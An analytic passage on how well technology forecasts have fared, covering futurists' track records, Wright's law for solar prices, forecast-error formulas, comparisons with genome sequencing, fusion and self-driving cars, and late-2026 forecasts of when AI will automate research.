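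The programmer Dan Luu found much lower accuracy among professional futurists. Luu chose them from Wikipedia's list of futurists and counted near misses as wrong. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% (4 of 59 correct), and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu objects that Arb Research gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which can hardly be wrong.

The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's survey and reports winning all 23 of his bets. He mostly bets against other people's wild predictions, so he can't use this method to foresee a big change until it is very likely. The software engineer Steve Yegge took more risks and got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Luu argues that Yegge and Microsoft's executives of the 1990s knew their subjects in detail, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything.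 This is plausible, but Luu chose the good forecasters from memory, and people tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right. Yegge was also predicting only five to ten years ahead in most cases.

Kurzweil's accuracy scores vary widely with the grading. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86%, while Luu's 7% comes from the same Wikipedia list of predictions. Volunteers from the blog LessWrong graded 105 statements that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. These are shares of votes, and Luu points out that averaging the votes on each statement leaves only 3 of the 105 that round to "true". An earlier audit of his forecasts for 2009 found about as many right as wrong. By either count, he did much worse at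 twenty years than at ten.

Many of Kurzweil's errors came from assuming that trends would speed up. In 2001 he wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year and would grow by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu gives the actual American rate as about 0.2 years per year. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotubes to replace transistors by 2019. That forecast required a new kind of device, and it failed even though it was about computers, the field that did best in Albright's study.

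Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better studies of long-range forecasting and concluded that we can learn very little from old forecasts. Some are easy to check, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million in 2000, when the true figure was about 370. But nobody can grade a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without deciding what a high-IQ machine is. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and researchers seldom have a simple baseline, such as extending a trend line, to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser also found it hard to learn from a new study of long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy funded. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known experiments on expert forecasts, reported mostly on horizons of five years or less.

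The roboticist Rodney Brooks has since set a better example. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) is the first yearly scoring of his own predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space, all with dates up to 2050. Until more forecasters do this, a single hit rate for futurism would mean little, because the scores above range from 3% to 100% and much of the spread comes from the marking rules and the choice of questions.

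### Prices are easier to forecast

Forecasts of price have a much better record. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, observed that the cost of an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law says that the cost of a unit after *x* units is

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

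Solar panels fit the law unusually well. In *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020), Max Roser of Our World in Data gives a price of $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after inflation. Over the same years total installed capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to about 580,000. Therefore

b = ln(106 / 0.38) / ln(580,000 / 0.3) = 5.63 / 14.5 ≈ 0.39

and each doubling cut the price by about 24%. Roser fits a line through all the years, not only the two ends, and gets 20%. The gap matters over 21 doublings, because at 20% the 2019 price would have been about a dollar.

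In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law and five other formulas on 62 technologies, using each technology's earlier prices to predict its later ones. Wright's law did best. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which price falls by a steady percentage each year, did nearly as well because production of most technologies also grows exponentially. If *x* grows as e^(gt), then x^(−b) falls as e^(−bgt), which is a steady percentage a year. It is therefore hard to tell from past prices whether building more units makes a technology cheaper or whether it would have become cheaper anyway.

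In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong such forecasts usually are, using 53 technologies. They treated the price as drifting steadily downwards with random jolts each year. A simplified version of their result gives the typical error in the logarithm of the price as

error ≈ K · √(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of the yearly jolts, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and *m* is how many years of data the forecaster has. The second term arises because the forecaster has to estimate the trend, and any error in the slope adds more to the forecast error the further ahead the forecast looks. With round figures for solar panels (a fall of 10% a year, K of 0.15 and 33 years of data), the error at ten years is 0.54. The central forecast is 37% of today's price, with about a two-in-three chance that the actual price will be between 21%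 and 63% of today's.

That range is wide, but it reflects the uncertainty. It applies only to products people can already buy, and it probably makes technology in general look better than it is, because products that failed early leave no long series of prices. Nobody can draw such a curve for mechanosynthesis, which still has no product to price.

### Why small units improve faster

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*, offer an explanation for Wright's law that also shows why some technologies improve faster than others. In their model, a design has many components, and changing one forces changes in others, so each change affects *d* components in all. An inventor picks a component, tries random new versions of all the affected components, and keeps them only if their combined cost falls. Random improvements become rarer as the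 design gets better, and this happens much faster when *d* is large, because several components have to come out well at the same time.

In this model, cost scales as the number of attempts to the power −1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve one component by itself. If attempts grow in proportion to production, this is Wright's law with b = 1/(γd). The table uses γ = 1.

| Components affected by each change | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
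|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 10 | 7% |

This simple model leaves out most of what engineers do, but it matches a familiar difficulty in mechanosynthesis, where changing one part of the process alters how the others behave. CBN's carbon tool, for example, behaves very differently on bare silicon than on hydrogen-coated silicon.

Building a technology in small units helps because its makers get more attempts. A gigawatt of solar capacity takes about 2.5 million 400-watt panels, while a gigawatt of nuclear capacity takes one large reactor. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies of very different sizes and found that the smaller ones tended to spread faster, fall in cost faster and expose investors to less risk. This is a correlation, and small products also tend to be simpler and less heavily regulated,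 so size may not be the cause.

Engineers learn by repeating the whole operation, so molecular manufacturing is slow to improve, even though it builds with the smallest possible units. Placing one atom takes a room-sized microscope and several minutes. A solar factory may finish thousands of panels in the time it takes to place a few dozen atoms.

### Solar panels, genomes, fusion and cars

Five features of machine learning may help explain which speculative technologies arrive on time: an existing trend, small repeatable units, partial products that people will buy, quick trials, and tools inherited from another industry. Four other technologies provide a test of each feature.

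Bell Labs made the first practical solar cell in 1954. It was far too expensive for ordinary use, but satellites needed power at almost any price, and later buyers wanted it for remote telephone equipment and pocket calculators. Even an inefficient panel produces some electricity, and makers could use the chip industry's methods for purifying silicon. Cheap solar power still took about sixty years to arrive, and the International Energy Agency then underestimated its growth in one annual outlook after another.

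The cost of sequencing a human genome fell much faster after 2007 than before. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put it at about $95 million in 2001 and $9 million in 2007, a decline roughly in line with that of computing costs. Had it kept halving every two years, it would have been over $2 million in 2011, but it was under $8,000. New machines had begun to read hundreds of millions of short DNA fragments side by side on one slide, using enzymes from living cells to do the chemistry. A nanofactory would need this kind of parallel molecular work. It was possible in sequencing because copying DNA is a single reaction that enzymes already did well, and because laboratories could use short or imperfect reads.

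Physicists measure progress toward fusion power by multiplying the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. That product rose more than ten-thousandfold between about 1970 and the late 1990s, so Clarke's guess in 1960 that fusion might be powering huge factories before the end of the century was not foolish. But each step needed a bigger machine, and the next one, the international reactor ITER, became one of the most expensive scientific projects in history. Governments signed the agreement to build it in 2006, and in 2024 its managers moved the start of operation with full fusion fuel to 2039. In December 2022 an American laser facility got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel target hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. A fusion plant can't sell electricity until it generates more than it uses. Fusion researchers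 had a clear numerical measure and made steady gains on it, which many nanotechnologists lacked, but fusion power is still decades late.

Self-driving cars arrived late despite having nearly every advantage. Their developers could use existing cameras, graphics chips and neural networks, and carmakers sold partial versions as driver assistance. By Luu's account, Kurzweil had expected self-driving cars by 2010. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025. Most of the delay came from rare events. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night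 at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to drive that far. Proving that a reaction can work a billion times in a row is slow for the same reason, because even quick trials take a long time when so many are needed.

| Technology | Trend | Small units | Buyers for a partial version | Quick trials | Inherited tools | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Steady | Yes | Satellites, then remote sites | Fairly | Silicon from chip-making | After 60 years, then faster than official forecasts |
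| Genome sequencing | Steady, then much faster | Yes | Laboratories | Yes | Natural enzymes | Early |
| Fusion power | Steady until the 1990s | No | None | No | Few | Decades late |
| Self-driving cars | Uneven | Yes | Driver assistance | Quick to run, slow to prove | Cameras, chips, neural networks | About ten years late, city by city |

The trend is the least reliable guide, because fusion had one and sequencing departed from its own. Small units and buyers for imperfect versions distinguish the two successes from fusion more clearly. Self-driving cars had both and were still late, which suggests that mistakes must also do little harm. A driving error can kill someone, whereas a laboratory can repeat a faulty sequencing run.

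### What hindsight adds

These lessons rely on hindsight. In 1990, 36 years after the first practical solar cell, solar panels supplied a negligible share of the world's electricity and looked as stalled as neural networks did before 2012.

The five features would not have picked out neural networks in advance either. Genetic algorithms, which improve a program through random changes and selection, ran on the same increasingly cheap chips and could be tested just as quickly. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 most computing would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms. Neural networks became the basis of modern AI, while genetic algorithms remained a specialist tool. Cheap computing made it likely that some method would succeed, but it wasn't enough to predict which one.

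A fair test would use technologies whose outcomes are still unknown and record predicted dates and probabilities now. AI forecasters have started to do this.

### Forecasting AI in late 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the coding at a leading company and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. This record is far better than any Luu found for a professional futurist, but it covers a much shorter period.

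The group's dates have shifted several times since. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This means a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no people than have the best human researchers and no AI. In November all the contributors said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

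They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the models' combined test score had been rising by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. If AI causes 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

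A surprise that large could mean the forecasters' model was too slow or the measurement is too high. They mostly drew the first conclusion. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, and the same calculation would then put AI's own contribution at 1.24, which is much less alarming. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one company's partly redacted data and one guess about causes.

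Lifland and colleagues reached their date by several routes, which differ in how much they assume.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | The present pace continues, with no further speed-up |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 | One company's trend continues |
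| Extend the gain in research speed from each point of test score | July or December 2027 | That gain keeps growing |
| Extend staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 | The staff are right, and growth is exponential |
| Run the group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 | February 2027 | Automation keeps speeding up further automation |

The first four rows extend trends, and only the last includes a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. Removing that loop delays the predicted date of an automated researcher by five months to about a year and a half, so the prediction doesn't depend mainly on the loop.

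However, the trends are short, because the faster pace began only in October 2025. Farmer and Lafond's formula, which they derived for prices, gives a rough estimate of how much a short record increases forecast errors. Forecasts based on one year of data have errors about a third larger than those based on thirteen years when looking one year ahead, and about 80% larger when looking three years ahead. A forecast for late 2027 is therefore less uncertain than the short record suggests, but one for 2030 would be much more uncertain.

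Extrapolating a trend in AI progress is easier than deciding what point on it counts as arrival. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's group used to extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but they admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that no one knows what length would amount to replacing human programmers, or whether any finite length would. Their newer measures have a similar problem, since a model can score well on every gradeable task and still disappoint an employer. Luu made this complaint about an earlier, more elaborate AI forecast, in which careful modelling could not make up for an unsupported guess about future chip prices. Depending on that guess, the forecast's probability ranged from 34% to 88%.

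The project's bolder claim is a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. This estimate rests largely on an untested loop in which AI speeds up its own development. If an automated researcher appears in the second half of 2027, AI will have only months to extend its advantage from research to everything else, which is faster than ordinary trends move. METR's data show some speed-up, but nobody has yet seen whether it continues once progress is limited by compute for experiments rather than researchers' time.

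The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a podcast debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November, summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that planning was urgent either way.

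The 2027 and 2040 dates also refer to different milestones. AI research on a computer has all five features above, and little is lost when an experiment fails. Full automation presumably includes nursing, plumbing and other work where trials are slow and mistakes hurt people, so it is more like self-driving cars. The comparison cases therefore support an early date for automating well-specified research and a later one for automating everything. They don't help predict an intelligence explosion, because none of the four technologies could make its own designers more capable.

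Erdil's figures also imply a higher yearly chance over the next few years than later. If one treats the two milestones as the same, a 20% chance by the start of 2029 is roughly 10% a year, and reaching 50% by 2040 takes only about 4% a year after that. Such a drop would make sense if the rapid growth in AI compute and spending slows towards 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, before counting any help from AI.

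Both debaters made checkable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The test scores will give an earlier signal. If the loop is getting stronger, Anthropic's models should soon gain clearly more than 29 points a year, but if AI has given research a single boost, the gain should stay near that figure.
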